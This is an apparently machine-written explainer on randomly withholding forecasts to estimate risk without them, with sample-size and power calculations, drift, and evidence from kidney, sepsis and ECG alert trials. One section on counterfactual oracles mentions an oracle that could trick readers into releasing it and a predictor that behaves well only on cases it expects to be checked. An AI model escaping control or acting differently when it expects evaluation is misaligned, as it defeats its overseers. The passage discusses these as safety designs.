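# Learning from forecasts withheld rarely and at random: sample size, estimation and harm

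## Why some forecasts are withheld at random

A forecast can change the event it predicts. When a navigation service reports light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and it fills up. When a doctor reads that a patient is at high risk of a complication, the doctor treats the patient and may prevent it. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the worry back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Often forecasts are made in order to change the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes US school districts that predict each student's chance of graduating and then spend extra help on those with a low chance.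 When that help enables a student to graduate, the forecast looks wrong.

Once people act on a system's forecasts, the recorded outcomes no longer show what would have happened without the forecasts, and those outcomes are the data for fitting the next version. One remedy is to withhold a small share of forecasts at random and learn only from those cases. However, some people then go without a warning that would have helped them.

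### How a useful warning spoils its own training data

Pre-eclampsia is a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk of it but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors use a score called ASPRE, based on early ultrasound scans, to help decide which patients need aspirin. In *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues use the score in an illustration that they admit is somewhat exaggerated. In a group of patients with identical readings, 60% develop pre-eclampsia under normal care without the score. (This figure already reflects some treatment, since doctors give some of these patients aspirin on their own judgement.) When doctors start using the score, it flags the group, nearly all of them get aspirin, and the risk drops to about 2%.

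So far the score has worked well. Then statisticians refit it to recent records, in which about 2% of patients with these readings developed pre-eclampsia, so the new score gives their risk as 2%. Doctors who trust it see no reason to pay these patients special attention, and the risk climbs to something like 70%, ten percentage points higher than if the score had never been introduced. The increase presumably comes from patients whom doctors would once have treated on suspicion but now leave untreated because the score is low.

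A refitted risk score can mislead even when nobody has made a statistical error. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) shows this formally. The first score estimates the risk given a patient's characteristics, while the refitted one estimates the risk given those characteristics and given that somebody computed the old score and handed it out. Replacing the old score with the new one removes the condition under which the new one was right. The paper uses influenza as an analogy. Widespread vaccination makes the disease look like a minor risk, and a naive reading of the new figures would suggest that vaccination is no longer necessary.

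Repeated refitting does not cure this. In the model of Liley and colleagues, a higher score always prompts more intervention and hence a lower risk, so each refit overshoots in the opposite direction from the last. If people respond steeply enough, the scores end up alternating permanently between two values. If the response is mild, the scores settle on a figure that correctly predicts the risk after everyone has reacted to it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give a case where such a stable score is plainly not a success. A patient has a 50% risk untreated and 10% treated, and doctors treat in proportion to the score. The score would settle at perhaps 30%, prompting a milder intervention than the untreated risk calls for, and the patient's risk would stay at 30%.

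Checking a model goes wrong in the same way as refitting it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that forecasts a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the fall doesn't happen, and the model appears to overestimate risk. The models that prompt the most successful treatment could therefore look the least accurate. The paper also describes the opposite loop, in which a model predicts 9% survival for a patient and doctors reserve a life-support machine for patients above 10%. The patient dies, and the retrained model predicts zero survival for such patients. That patient would be better off if the forecast had been withheld, but withholding is harder to design when the forecasts are warnings that help patients.

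Models need refitting because risk changes as populations and medical practice change. The original data, from before the score's introduction, were clean, but they become outdated. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* treats every prediction model as having an expiry date, usually unstated. Clean data are therefore needed repeatedly, and ordinary records stop supplying them after the first deployment.

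### The risk without a forecast and the risk with one

The no-forecast risk, f, is the probability of the event when a person gets no forecast. The with-forecast risk, g, is the probability when the person gets one and people respond to it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use the same letters and define f as the risk under standard practice, including any precautions people take on their own.

An invented example makes the difference concrete. A service issues 100,000 forecasts a year, one per person, about some harmful event. Without a forecast 20% of people take precautions, and with one 60% do. The event strikes 2.3% of those who take no precautions and 0.8% of those who take them. Assume that no other forecast of the event reaches the people who go without this one. Then:

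f = 0.20 × 0.8% + 0.80 × 2.3% = 2.0%

g = 0.60 × 0.8% + 0.40 × 2.3% = 1.4%

The difference of 0.6 percentage points is the excess harm, h, which is the added probability of a bad outcome for a person who goes without the forecast. If everyone gets a forecast, 1,400 events occur in the year instead of 2,000. A predictor refitted to that year's records will estimate the risk at 1.4%, which understates the risk without a forecast by 30%.

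Collecting more of the same records only makes the estimate of 1.4% more precise. That figure could result either from a no-forecast risk of 2.0% and the response just described, or from a no-forecast risk of 1.4% and a public that ignores forecasts. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove the stronger result that even someone who knew how a score's accuracy translates into prevented events could not recover f from the outcomes of people who had received the score.

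Whether f is the right forecast depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to take precautions needs f, because they need to know how bad things would be if the forecast changed nothing. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that once somebody has read a forecast, the premise that nobody reads it is false, so the forecast describes the wrong world. This objection is correct for some purposes, such as a hospital manager's decision about how many beds to keep free, which requires g.

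Requiring a forecast to remain true after publication creates its own problems. Heitzig imagines a startup whose investors will read the forecast of its success, and for which announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would in each case make the number come true. Whoever chooses among these values sets the founder's chance of success, so Heitzig proposes reporting a set of values instead of one. This problem doesn't arise when people act to prevent the outcome a forecast warns of. The model of Liley and colleagues has exactly one self-consistent value, but it is the same kind of middling number that left the patient above at 30%.

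### Drawing the withheld cases

Observing f requires creating cases in which no forecast affects the outcome. A case is withheld if a random draw keeps its forecast from everyone who could act on it, whether the service made the forecast or only could have made it. A case is exposed if its forecast reaches someone who could act on it. The withholding rate, ε, is the probability that the draw withholds a given case, and the withheld cases from a period form its holdout set. Apart from chance variation, events in the holdout set occur at the no-forecast risk, so a model fitted to that set estimates that risk.

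Forecasts have to be withheld at random because people would otherwise have reasons for the cases they chose. Doctors asked to pick patients who could do without a score would pick the ones who looked safe, and a model fitted to those patients would underestimate the danger for the rest. Random selection makes the patients with and without scores alike on average, including in ways that nobody recorded.

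Patients who got a score but no treatment are not a substitute for patients whose forecasts were withheld at random. In the invented example, 40% of exposed people take no precautions. Their risk is 2.3%, which is higher than f because some people would take precautions even without a forecast. The problem is worse in real cases. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that clinicians base their decisions partly on things they see in a patient that the score leaves out. A patient who went untreated despite a high score is therefore probably unusual. Recording who got aspirin doesn't fully fix the comparison, because the clinician's reasons remain unrecorded. In many settings, the response to a score is also spread across several small changes, such as more frequent appointments or a lower threshold for further tests.

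Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues allow a "natural" holdout set, such as the patients of a practitioner who never adopted the score, provided that both the patients and the practitioner's habits are typical. This is a strong assumption, because a doctor who declines a tool that colleagues use may differ from them in other ways.

### Two origins of the idea

The clinical version began as a short proposal by Liley and colleagues to leave the score uncalculated for some patients in each period and fit the next score to data from those patients. They noted that if the patients are chosen at random, the arrangement resembles a clinical trial and also measures the score's effect. They added that the held-out patients lose the benefit of the score and that this needs careful ethical thought. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues later developed the proposal into a full method, including a way to choose the size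 of the holdout set.

A parallel line of work started from a fear of manipulation. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an oracle, meaning an AI that does nothing except answer questions, and assume the worst about it. It is arbitrarily intelligent, it maximises reward, and some answer exists that would trick its readers into releasing it. Their counterfactual oracle earns reward only when nobody reads the answer. With a small probability an "erasure" event, E, hides the answer o from every human. An automated system then waits for the true value F and scores the answer against it. In all other episodes people read the answer and the oracle earns nothing. The reward is

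R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule: a rule whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Negative squared error, −(F − o)², is a common choice. Writing ε for the probability of erasure and 𝔼 for an expected value, the oracle's expected reward is then

𝔼[R] = −ε · { Var(F | E) + (𝔼[F | E] − o)² }

Nobody reads o in an erasure, so o can't affect the variance or expected value of F there. The oracle controls only the squared gap, which is zero when o = 𝔼[F | E], the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. For a yes-or-no event, that value is f. The rate ε multiplies the whole expression, so the best answer is the same whether erasures happen once in ten episodes or once in a million. But a lower rate means less frequent feedback, which a learner needs to get near the best answer.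 The small neural network that Armstrong and O'Rourke trained this way learned only from erased episodes.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached much the same design from ordinary machine learning. *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a machine that consults a human with a tiny probability, say 0.001%, and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the human would have said. If the machine cannot predict when it will consult the human, this is a conditional prediction of what the human says when consulted. The probability must stay above zero, mainly because the predictor needs some training data.

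In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano turns this into a general method. People label a random subset of the cases that a working system meets and keep training the system on them, but they draw each case only after the system has committed to an answer. A capable predictor that could tell in advance which cases would count might answer well on those and differently on the others. An unpredictable draw prevents this, so good behaviour on the training cases carries over to the rest. Christiano considers the full precaution unnecessary for most present uses. A regression model in a hospital will not try to predict the draw, but the staff might, and a doctor who knows which patient is due to go without a score can rearrange the patient list.

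Wei Dai's post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* treats each erasure as the random selection of an episode for training. Dai adds that the oracle's output must not influence the outcome used to score it, and that learning must never stop, so that the oracle can adjust when the world changes. Dai also thought it misleading to call the design safe without qualification, partly because training may produce a system that pursues something other than accuracy in the current episode.

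A commenter on the post raised a more practical problem. If several groups run such oracles and each separately draws which answers to hide, many of the other oracles' answers will be public during one oracle's hidden episodes. Armstrong and O'Rourke had forbidden a small version of this by ruling that nobody may put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure.

The idea is still used in a purely hypothetical form. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), propose asking an AI for the probability of an event on the assumption that its output has no influence, for instance because somebody deletes it at once. They note that if this assumption contradicts everything in the training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could pass as valid. Actually deleting a few answers would help, because the assumption that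 nobody read the answer would then describe real cases with known outcomes.

### The dilemma in numbers

With 100,000 forecasts a year and ε at 1%, 1,000 people randomly receive no forecast. About 20 of them suffer the event, including about 6 who would have escaped it with a forecast. Those 20 events are the year's only evidence of what the danger looks like and whom it affects. With ε at 10%, the holdout set includes 10,000 people and about 200 events, and about 60 people are harmed who would have escaped with a forecast.

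At both rates, a forecast would have prevented three in every ten observed events. Lowering the rate therefore doesn't reduce the harm per observed event, but spreads both the harm and the learning over a longer time. Ten years at 1% would yield the same 200 events as one year at 10% and harm the same 60 people. If the risk has changed in the meantime, the early events reflect a danger that no longer exists in that form.

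## Working out how many withheld cases are needed

How many forecasts a service has to withhold depends on what it wants to learn. Several hundred cases can give a rough estimate of the average risk when no forecast is given. Showing that forecasts change outcomes can take several thousand, because the service must then detect a small difference between two small risks. The number of cases needed to fit a full predictor, which must also tell high-risk people from low-risk ones, grows with the number of characteristics the predictor uses.

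### Estimating the average risk

Suppose a service issues N forecasts in a period and withholds each with probability ε, so that the holdout set contains about εN cases. Each case ends in the event with probability f, and a single yes-or-no outcome of this kind has variance f(1 − f). Averaging independent outcomes divides the variance by their number. The share of events in the holdout set, written f̂, therefore has variance

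Var(f̂) = f(1 − f) / (εN)

The square root of this is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. The invented service makes 100,000 forecasts a year, with a no-forecast risk of 2.0% and a with-forecast risk of 1.4%. At ε = 1%, the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or 0.44 percentage points, and the interval runs from roughly 1.1% to 2.9%. The symmetric formula is slightly off with only 20 events, and an exact calculation gives about 1.2% to 3.1%. At ε = 10%, there are ten times as many withheld cases and the interval is about a third as wide, at 2.0% plus or minus 0.27 points.

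The interval at 1% includes 1.4%, the misleading figure from exposed cases. After a year, the holdout estimate is only modestly better than the misleading figure, since its standard error is 0.44 points and the misleading figure is wrong by 0.6. With fewer than about 540 withheld cases, the standard error would exceed 0.6 points, and the misleading figure would typically be closer to the truth. However, the holdout estimate's error shrinks as cases accumulate, while the misleading figure's 0.6-point error does not.

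### Rare events

For a rarer event the interval gets narrower in percentage points but wider in proportion to the risk, and the proportion is usually what matters to someone deciding whether to take precautions. Dividing the standard error by f gives approximately

relative error ≈ 1 / √(number of events)

Twenty events give a relative error of about 22%, and 100 events give 10%. Observing 100 events requires 5,000 withheld cases if the risk is 2%, and 100,000 if it is 0.1%. At a risk of 0.01% it requires a million, so the invented service would have to withhold every forecast for ten years.

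The same limit applies to fitted models. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, studied the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes and proved that, when events are rare, the variance of its estimated coefficients shrinks with the number of events, not the number of cases. Wang also proved that an analyst can discard most of the non-events without losing precision in large samples, as long as those kept still greatly outnumber the events. For a holdout set, staff could therefore trace the full records of only the 20 patients who had the event and a few hundred who didn't, but the service still had to withhold 1,000 forecasts to find those 20. The common practice of duplicating events to balance the data adds no information, and Wang showed that it can make the estimates worse.

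A holdout set of n cases may contain no events. If each case has a risk f of an event, the probability of this is (1 − f)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when f is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) therefore recommended that surgeons who reported complication rates of zero use 3/n as the upper 95% limit on the risk when they had more than 30 cases. By this rule, a thousand withheld cases without an event are compatible with a risk of up to 0.3%. If the true risk were 0.1%, a thousand cases would contain no event 37% of the time, and anyone who relied on the raw estimate would wrongly conclude that there was no risk.

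### Detecting that forecasts change outcomes

A service may want to know whether its forecasts affect outcomes before it pays for a permanent holdout. If f and g are equal, ordinary records are good enough and nobody needs to go without a forecast. The natural test compares the event rates among withheld and exposed cases. The variances of the two rates add up:

Var(f̂ − ĝ) = f(1 − f) / (εN) + g(1 − g) / ((1 − ε)N)

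At ε = 1% the withheld cases contribute more than 99% of this variance, so knowing g almost perfectly hardly helps.

When f and g are close, both numerators are about equal to some value v, and the sum simplifies to v / (Nε(1 − ε)). An equal split gives 4v / N. The efficiency of the uneven split relative to the equal one is therefore 4ε(1 − ε), which is 36% at ε = 10% and about 4% at ε = 1%. Medical trials rarely use splits nearly this uneven. *Does nirsevimab prevent lower respiratory infections caused by respiratory syncytial virus?*, a commentary on a trial that gave the treatment to two patients for every one on placebo, reports that a 2:1 split needs 12% more participants than an equal one and a 3:1 split needs 33% more, in line with the formula. By the same formula, a 99:1 split needs about 25 times as many participants as an equal one.

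That comparison counts all cases, but exposed cases are no burden to the service. The lopsided split is better for keeping the number of withheld cases down. Detecting the invented service's effect takes about 7,300 withheld cases with an equal split and about 4,300 at ε = 1%.

Those figures come from a power calculation. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size, and *Monte Carlo Power Analysis for Small-System A/B Trials* (2026) gives 80% as the common target. For a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, the required number of withheld cases is

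n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × { f(1 − f) + g(1 − g) × ε/(1 − ε) } / h²

where 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, 0.84 sets the power and h is the excess harm, 0.6 percentage points for the invented service.

| | ε = 1% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld cases per year | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected events among them | 20 | 200 |
| Chance of detecting the effect within a year | 27% | 98% |
| Withheld cases for 80% power | about 4,300 | about 4,600 |
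| Time needed for 80% power | 4.3 years | 5.5 months |

Because h is squared in the sample-size formula, an effect half as large takes four times as many cases. If the event were ten times rarer and forecasts still prevented 30% of occurrences, the test would need about 44,000 withheld cases, or 44 years at ε = 1%. A year's holdout at 1% would miss the 0.6-point effect nearly three times in four, so finding no significant difference is very weak evidence that forecasts are harmless to the training data.

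Stopping early can shorten the wait. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first significant one produces too many false alarms, but group sequential designs control the overall error rate by setting a boundary for each interim check. *Let Them Peek* (2026) reports that such a design cut the expected duration of online experiments by 43.1%. The same reduction would shorten a 4.3-year wait to about 2.5 years, although a first check on a holdout set with ten events will rarely be conclusive. An uneven split still increases the sample needed under sequential testing. *Sequential boundaries approach in clinical trials with unequal allocation ratios* (Jafari, Ayatollahi and Behboodian, 2006) reports simulations in which a 2:1 split raised the average sample size of sequential tests by 12%, the same increase as for an ordinary trial.

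### A test that randomises the forecast itself

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a related test to run before deploying a predictor. The test, Outcome Performativity A/B Detection (OP-AB), uses a fair coin flip to give each case a forecast of 1 (the event will happen) or 0 (it won't), regardless of the case's features. It then uses a chi-squared test to compare how often the event followed each forecast, and reports an effect if chance alone would produce a difference at least as large no more than 5% of the time. The coin flip is necessary because a real predictor gives more 1s to people who are already at high risk, and their outcomes would differ from other people's even if nobody read the forecasts.

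OP-AB compares forecasts with each other, not with giving no forecast, so it cannot estimate the no-forecast risk. It also requires issuing arbitrary forecasts, which is more drastic than withholding them because, in a clinic, it would mean telling some high-risk patients that they are safe.

Gower-Winter and Krempl derive a formula for the number of cases per group. If the event follows the two forecasts with probabilities a and b, then

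N = 3.841 × { 2(a + b) − (a + b)² } / { 2(a − b)² }

For rates of 45% and 55% this gives 192 cases per group, and for 2.0% and 1.4% about 3,600. These numbers are too low for planning. The derivation sets the test statistic for average data equal to the detection threshold of 3.841, and with real data the statistic will fall below that threshold about half the time. The power is therefore roughly 50%, and reaching 80% takes about twice as many cases.

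In their simplest simulations, which used groups of 10 to 10,000 cases, ten per group were enough when the two forecasts led to very different event rates, but 10,000 were too few when the rates nearly matched. They call the combinations of rates that a given number of cases cannot distinguish "regions of indistinguishability". They also added artificial effects to public data sets and tested a random 10% of each. OP-AB worked over a wide range of effects in census records from about 32,000 people and a narrower range in a breast cancer data set with 569 patients.

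Gower-Winter and Krempl's one test on real behaviour used data from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left or right of the page. They treated the position as the forecast and a click as the outcome. In the full men's data, the position had a small but significant effect. OP-AB detected it in 5% of samples of 1,000, which is no better than the false-alarm rate, in 9% of samples of 10,000 and in 52% of samples of 100,000. After they discarded non-clicks until the data were balanced, OP-AB detected the effect in 23% of samples of 1,000. But a balanced sample of that size contains about 500 clicks. By their figures, only about 0.05% of recommendations led to a click, so collecting 500 clicks would take around a million recommendations.

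OP-AB also assumes that forecasts affect everyone in a similar way. If a forecast raises the risk for some people and lowers it for others, these effects can cancel out in the average, and the test will detect no effect. Comparing withheld and exposed cases has the same limitation.

### What counts as one case

All of these formulas assume independent cases, but patients at the same clinic share doctors, habits and local conditions. Statisticians measure the resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clinics. The design effect is the factor by which the required sample changes as a result. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, derived a general formula for comparing two groups:

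design effect = 1 + (S − 1)ρ

S measures how unevenly the two groups are spread over the clinics. If every clinic withholds the same share of forecasts, S is close to zero and the design effect is 1 − ρ. Clustering then helps slightly, because comparing patients within a clinic cancels out the differences between clinics. If the service withholds forecasts from whole clinics, S is about m, the number of patients per clinic, and the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. In Vierron and Giraudeau's example of ten centres with ρ = 0.10, the design effect was 0.91 when the groups were spread nearly evenly and 4.28 when each centre was entirely in one group. They derived the formula for continuous measurements such as blood pressure, so it is only a guide for yes-or-no events.

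Even a modest correlation matters when clusters are large. *Improving hand hygiene of young children with a digital intervention* describes a trial that needed 31 children if they were randomised individually, but 123 if whole day care centres of 30 children were randomised, with ρ = 0.102. If the invented service withheld from ten whole clinics of 100 patients each and ρ were just 0.02, its 1,000 withheld cases would give as much information as about 340 independent ones.

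Withholding scores from whole clinics is still worth considering, because a doctor who sees scores for 99 patients in 100 may learn what affects the score and treat the hundredth patient accordingly. That would move the outcomes of withheld cases towards g. Withholding scores from the whole clinic prevents this but requires about three times as many cases in this example.

Collecting enough withheld cases takes far longer when the forecasts are about shared public events. Suppose a service forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run this month. Fifty thousand depositors may read the forecast, but there is only one outcome to learn from. Hiding the forecast from 1% of the depositors doesn't help, because the other 99% can still react to it and cause a run. A withheld case must therefore be a forecast that nobody sees. A service that makes 100 such forecasts a year and withholds 1% gets one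 usable outcome a year on average, and none in more than a third of years. Estimating an average risk of 30% to within ten percentage points takes about 80 outcomes, which would take about 80 years to collect at ε = 1% and eight years at ε = 10%.

Other forecasters make the wait even longer, because an outcome is usable only if they withhold their forecasts too. If two services each withhold 1% of the same forecasts by separate random draws, both withhold in only one case in 10,000. At 100 forecasts a year, that gives one usable case per century on average. If the services shared a single draw, both would withhold in one case in 100.

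### Outcomes that take years to arrive

We can learn nothing from a withheld case until its outcome is known. If the event is a heart attack within five years, the invented service at ε = 1% would need 4.3 years to gather enough cases for its test and another five for the last outcomes to come in. Gower-Winter and Krempl leave such delays out of their analysis. Each draw must also cover the whole outcome period, here five years. If the service makes a new draw every year, a person who goes without a forecast this year will almost certainly get one next year, and the five-year outcome will then reflect that forecast. Withholding forecasts for this long increases the harm to each person who goes without one.

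Online platforms face the same wait and usually rely on early signs. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that an effect seen early rarely changes direction later. In an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of them. The size of an effect is less stable than its direction. In an advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. Effects can also reverse. When Facebook removed some quality filters for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years.

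A forecasting service might learn fairly soon from early signs whether its forecasts affect outcomes. Early signs are less suitable for estimating the no-forecast risk, because the service needs to know how large that risk is. The workshop participants concluded that long experiments have no substitute, and that it takes a few of them even to check whether an early sign is reliable.

### How long cases stay useful

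A service with few withheld cases will want to pool several years of them, but drift (change over time in the no-forecast risk) limits how far back it can go. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) splits the error from using the latest r cases into a statistical part, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, and a drift part, which can only grow as r increases. The algorithm uses the data to choose a window without knowing the rate of drift, and its error bound is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window.

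For steady drift the balance is easy to calculate. Suppose the no-forecast risk changes by d per year and the service pools T years of withheld cases, with n cases in each. The cases are on average T/2 years old, so the estimate lags behind the present risk by dT/2, and

mean squared error ≈ f(1 − f) / (nT) + (dT/2)²

The typical error is smallest when the window T is the cube root of 2f(1 − f) / (nd²). If the invented service's risk moves by 0.2 percentage points a year, the best window at ε = 1% is about 2.1 years and the typical error is 0.37 points. At ε = 10%, the best window is one year and the error is 0.17 points. Waiting longer at 1% cannot reduce the error to 0.17 points, because the older cases describe a different risk. But drift also makes withholding more cases less effective, since ten times as many cases cut the error by a factor of 2.2, compared with 3.2 without drift.

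Real risks drift at very different speeds. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, researchers monitored three hospital models from 2014 to 2023 and recalibrated each when its predictions strayed. The model for deaths needed recalibrating twice, the one for pneumonia four times and the one for readmissions six times. For the last two, the average gap between recalibrations was shorter than the 4.3 years that the invented service needs for its test at 1%. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore take the withheld cases from as close as possible to the next refit, so that they are still recent when the new score comes into use.

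Some kinds of drift are easier to correct than others. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* analyses a Polish intensive-care registry from 2010 to 2020 and distinguishes level drift, where the overall risk changes but the relative importance of the predictors doesn't, from structural drift, where both change. The registry's mortality model showed level drift. Correcting level drift requires re-estimating only the baseline risk, so a holdout set can be useful even when it is much too small to fit a new model.

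Forecasts can cause drift. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast outside causes, such as an ageing population, with changes that a deployed model causes, such as a triage system altering which patients come to a hospital and when. Withholding one patient's score doesn't undo such a change, so the holdout set measures patients' risk without a forecast in a hospital that forecasts have already changed.

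Drift is less of a problem when comparing withheld and exposed cases, because both groups cover the same years and a change that raises or lowers both risks equally cancels out of the difference. A service that keeps ε constant, or compares cases only within the same year, can pool four years of data to test whether its forecasts affect outcomes, even when those years are too far apart to give a current estimate of f.

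## Estimating and justifying the harm of giving no warning

The invented example assumes that going without a forecast adds 0.6 percentage points to a person's risk. A real service has to estimate this excess harm before it can say whether withholding forecasts is defensible.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide to harm

In the invented example, the excess harm h = f − g is the product of two differences:

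h = (0.60 − 0.20) × (2.3% − 0.8%) = 0.6%

The first bracket is the share of people whom the forecast persuades to take precautions. The second is how much the precautions lower their risk. The predictor's accuracy appears in neither bracket, but it matters indirectly because a better predictor directs warnings to people who have more to gain from them. Even a perfectly accurate forecast has an h of zero if nobody acts on it or if nothing they can do helps, and a negative h if it prompts them to do something harmful. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a review of randomised trials, similarly notes that the effect of hospital monitoring may depend on the whole process from measurement to treatment, not just on the algorithm's accuracy.

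Withholding a forecast can cause harm other than the event it predicts. A farmer who doesn't get a monsoon forecast may plant the wrong crop, but the forecast can't change the monsoon, so nobody has to withhold it to avoid distorting the training data. The harm of withholding a forecast is therefore separate from the distortion caused by issuing it, although in medicine the two usually occur together.

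Estimating h takes a comparison between people who got a warning and similar people who didn't, and randomised trials of warnings provide exactly that.

### An accurate alert that did not help

Acute kidney injury is a sudden drop in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It causes no symptoms of its own, and doctors often miss it even though a routine blood test reveals it. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a pop-up alert in six hospitals of one US health system. Software checked blood results and randomly assigned each patient who met the definition to one of two groups. For 3,059 patients, the alert appeared whenever a doctor or other prescriber opened the record. The other 2,971 were withheld cases, for whom the software generated the same alert but showed it to nobody, so the withholding rate was about one half.

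The alert was almost always right, since it reported a condition that had already begun. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients turned out not to have it, because of laboratory errors. Yet within 14 days, 21.3% of the patients with alerts got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of those without. The death rate was 8.9% in both groups.

Both brackets of the formula help explain this. The alert changed what doctors did only slightly. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients instead of 34.8%, and recorded the diagnosis for 70% instead of 63%. Wilson and colleagues also note that no strategy is proven to limit the condition, so it isn't clear that doing more would have helped.

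In the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients with alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 without (8.6%). That puts h at −7.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −11.6 to −2.4. In the four teaching hospitals, a smaller share of patients died with alerts (7.9%) than without (9.0%), but chance could easily produce that difference.

It is hard to say how seriously to take the −7.0. The team had planned to compare hospitals, but it grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, and an extreme result in a small subgroup usually overstates the truth. But the 8.6% death rate among patients without alerts matched the rate for such patients in those hospitals two years before the trial, so the death rate among patients with alerts was the unusual one. Adjusting for differences between the patients lowered the relative risk of death from 1.82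 to 1.58, which still left an excess. The team looked for a mechanism in fluids, drugs, specialist consultations and the number of other alerts, and found none.

Later studies of kidney alerts are somewhat more favourable, though not on deaths. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, combined an alert with a package of recommended care in a trial of 2,208 patients, and found that treatment changed but outcomes did not. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no association between alerts and mortality, although kidney injury progressed less often with alerts. An alert may do better if it points to a specific action. Zoler (2022), in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, reports on a trial with more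 than 5,000 patients whose alerts identified drugs that could damage the kidneys further. Doctors stopped those drugs more often, and outcomes improved in a subgroup.

### Sepsis alerts and machine-learning warnings

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. In the SCREEN trial, reported in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024) tested sepsis alerts in five Saudi hospitals. The software generated an alert when a patient showed two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure, an altered mental state) within 12 hours. At first it hid the alerts on every ward. Wards then switched to visible alerts in random order. The original plan, in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, was to switch five wards at a time.

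According to Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of 29,442 patients on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of 30,613 on wards with hidden alerts. From these raw figures, h is about zero. After statistical adjustment, however, the alerts lowered the risk of death by 15%, preventing one death for every 206 patients screened, which makes h about 0.5 points.

The two answers differ because of the staggered rollout. Most patients with hidden alerts came in 2019 and early 2020, and most with visible alerts came later, during the pandemic. At admission, 11.8% of patients with visible alerts had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of those with hidden alerts. Some adjustment was clearly necessary, and it plausibly favours the alerts, but the whole estimated benefit then depends on the statistical model. A physician's article in Sensible Medicine, *Sepsis Screening Decreases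 Mortality. Well, not really*, concludes that hospitals should not change their systems because of the trial. The adjusted results also included more new dialysis and more *Clostridioides difficile* infections, a known complication of antibiotics. A service that withholds a constant share of forecasts on every ward avoids the timing problem, because both groups then cover the same months.

Some machine-learning warnings have done better. CONCERN looks for signs of deterioration in the patterns of nurses' record-keeping. Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that it detected decline nearly two days earlier than traditional methods. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in a randomised trial in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in units with the system and 0.95% in units without it. The difference of 0.4 percentage points is one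 death per 250 patients.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports a larger figure, from a randomised trial of a system that reads heart tracings and alerts doctors to high-risk patients. Among those patients, 0.2% died of heart disease with the alert and 2.4% without it. This was a secondary outcome with few deaths, and the wide confidence interval includes a benefit half as large.

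Other trials measure mainly whether people act. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial in a Thai hospital where a machine-learning sepsis alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median wait fell from 50 minutes to 46. These results are evidence about the first bracket of the formula, but a four-minute gain leaves the second very uncertain.

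| Warning | Bad outcome | Without warning | With warning | h (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney alert, two non-teaching hospitals | Death within 14 days | 8.6% | 15.6% | −7.0 |
| Kidney alert, all six hospitals | Death within 14 days | 8.9% | 8.9% | about 0 |
| Sepsis alert (SCREEN), raw | Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.1% | 3.2% | about 0 |
| Sepsis alert (SCREEN), adjusted | Death in hospital within 90 days | – | – | about 0.5 |
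| CONCERN | Death in hospital | 0.95% | 0.55% | 0.4 |
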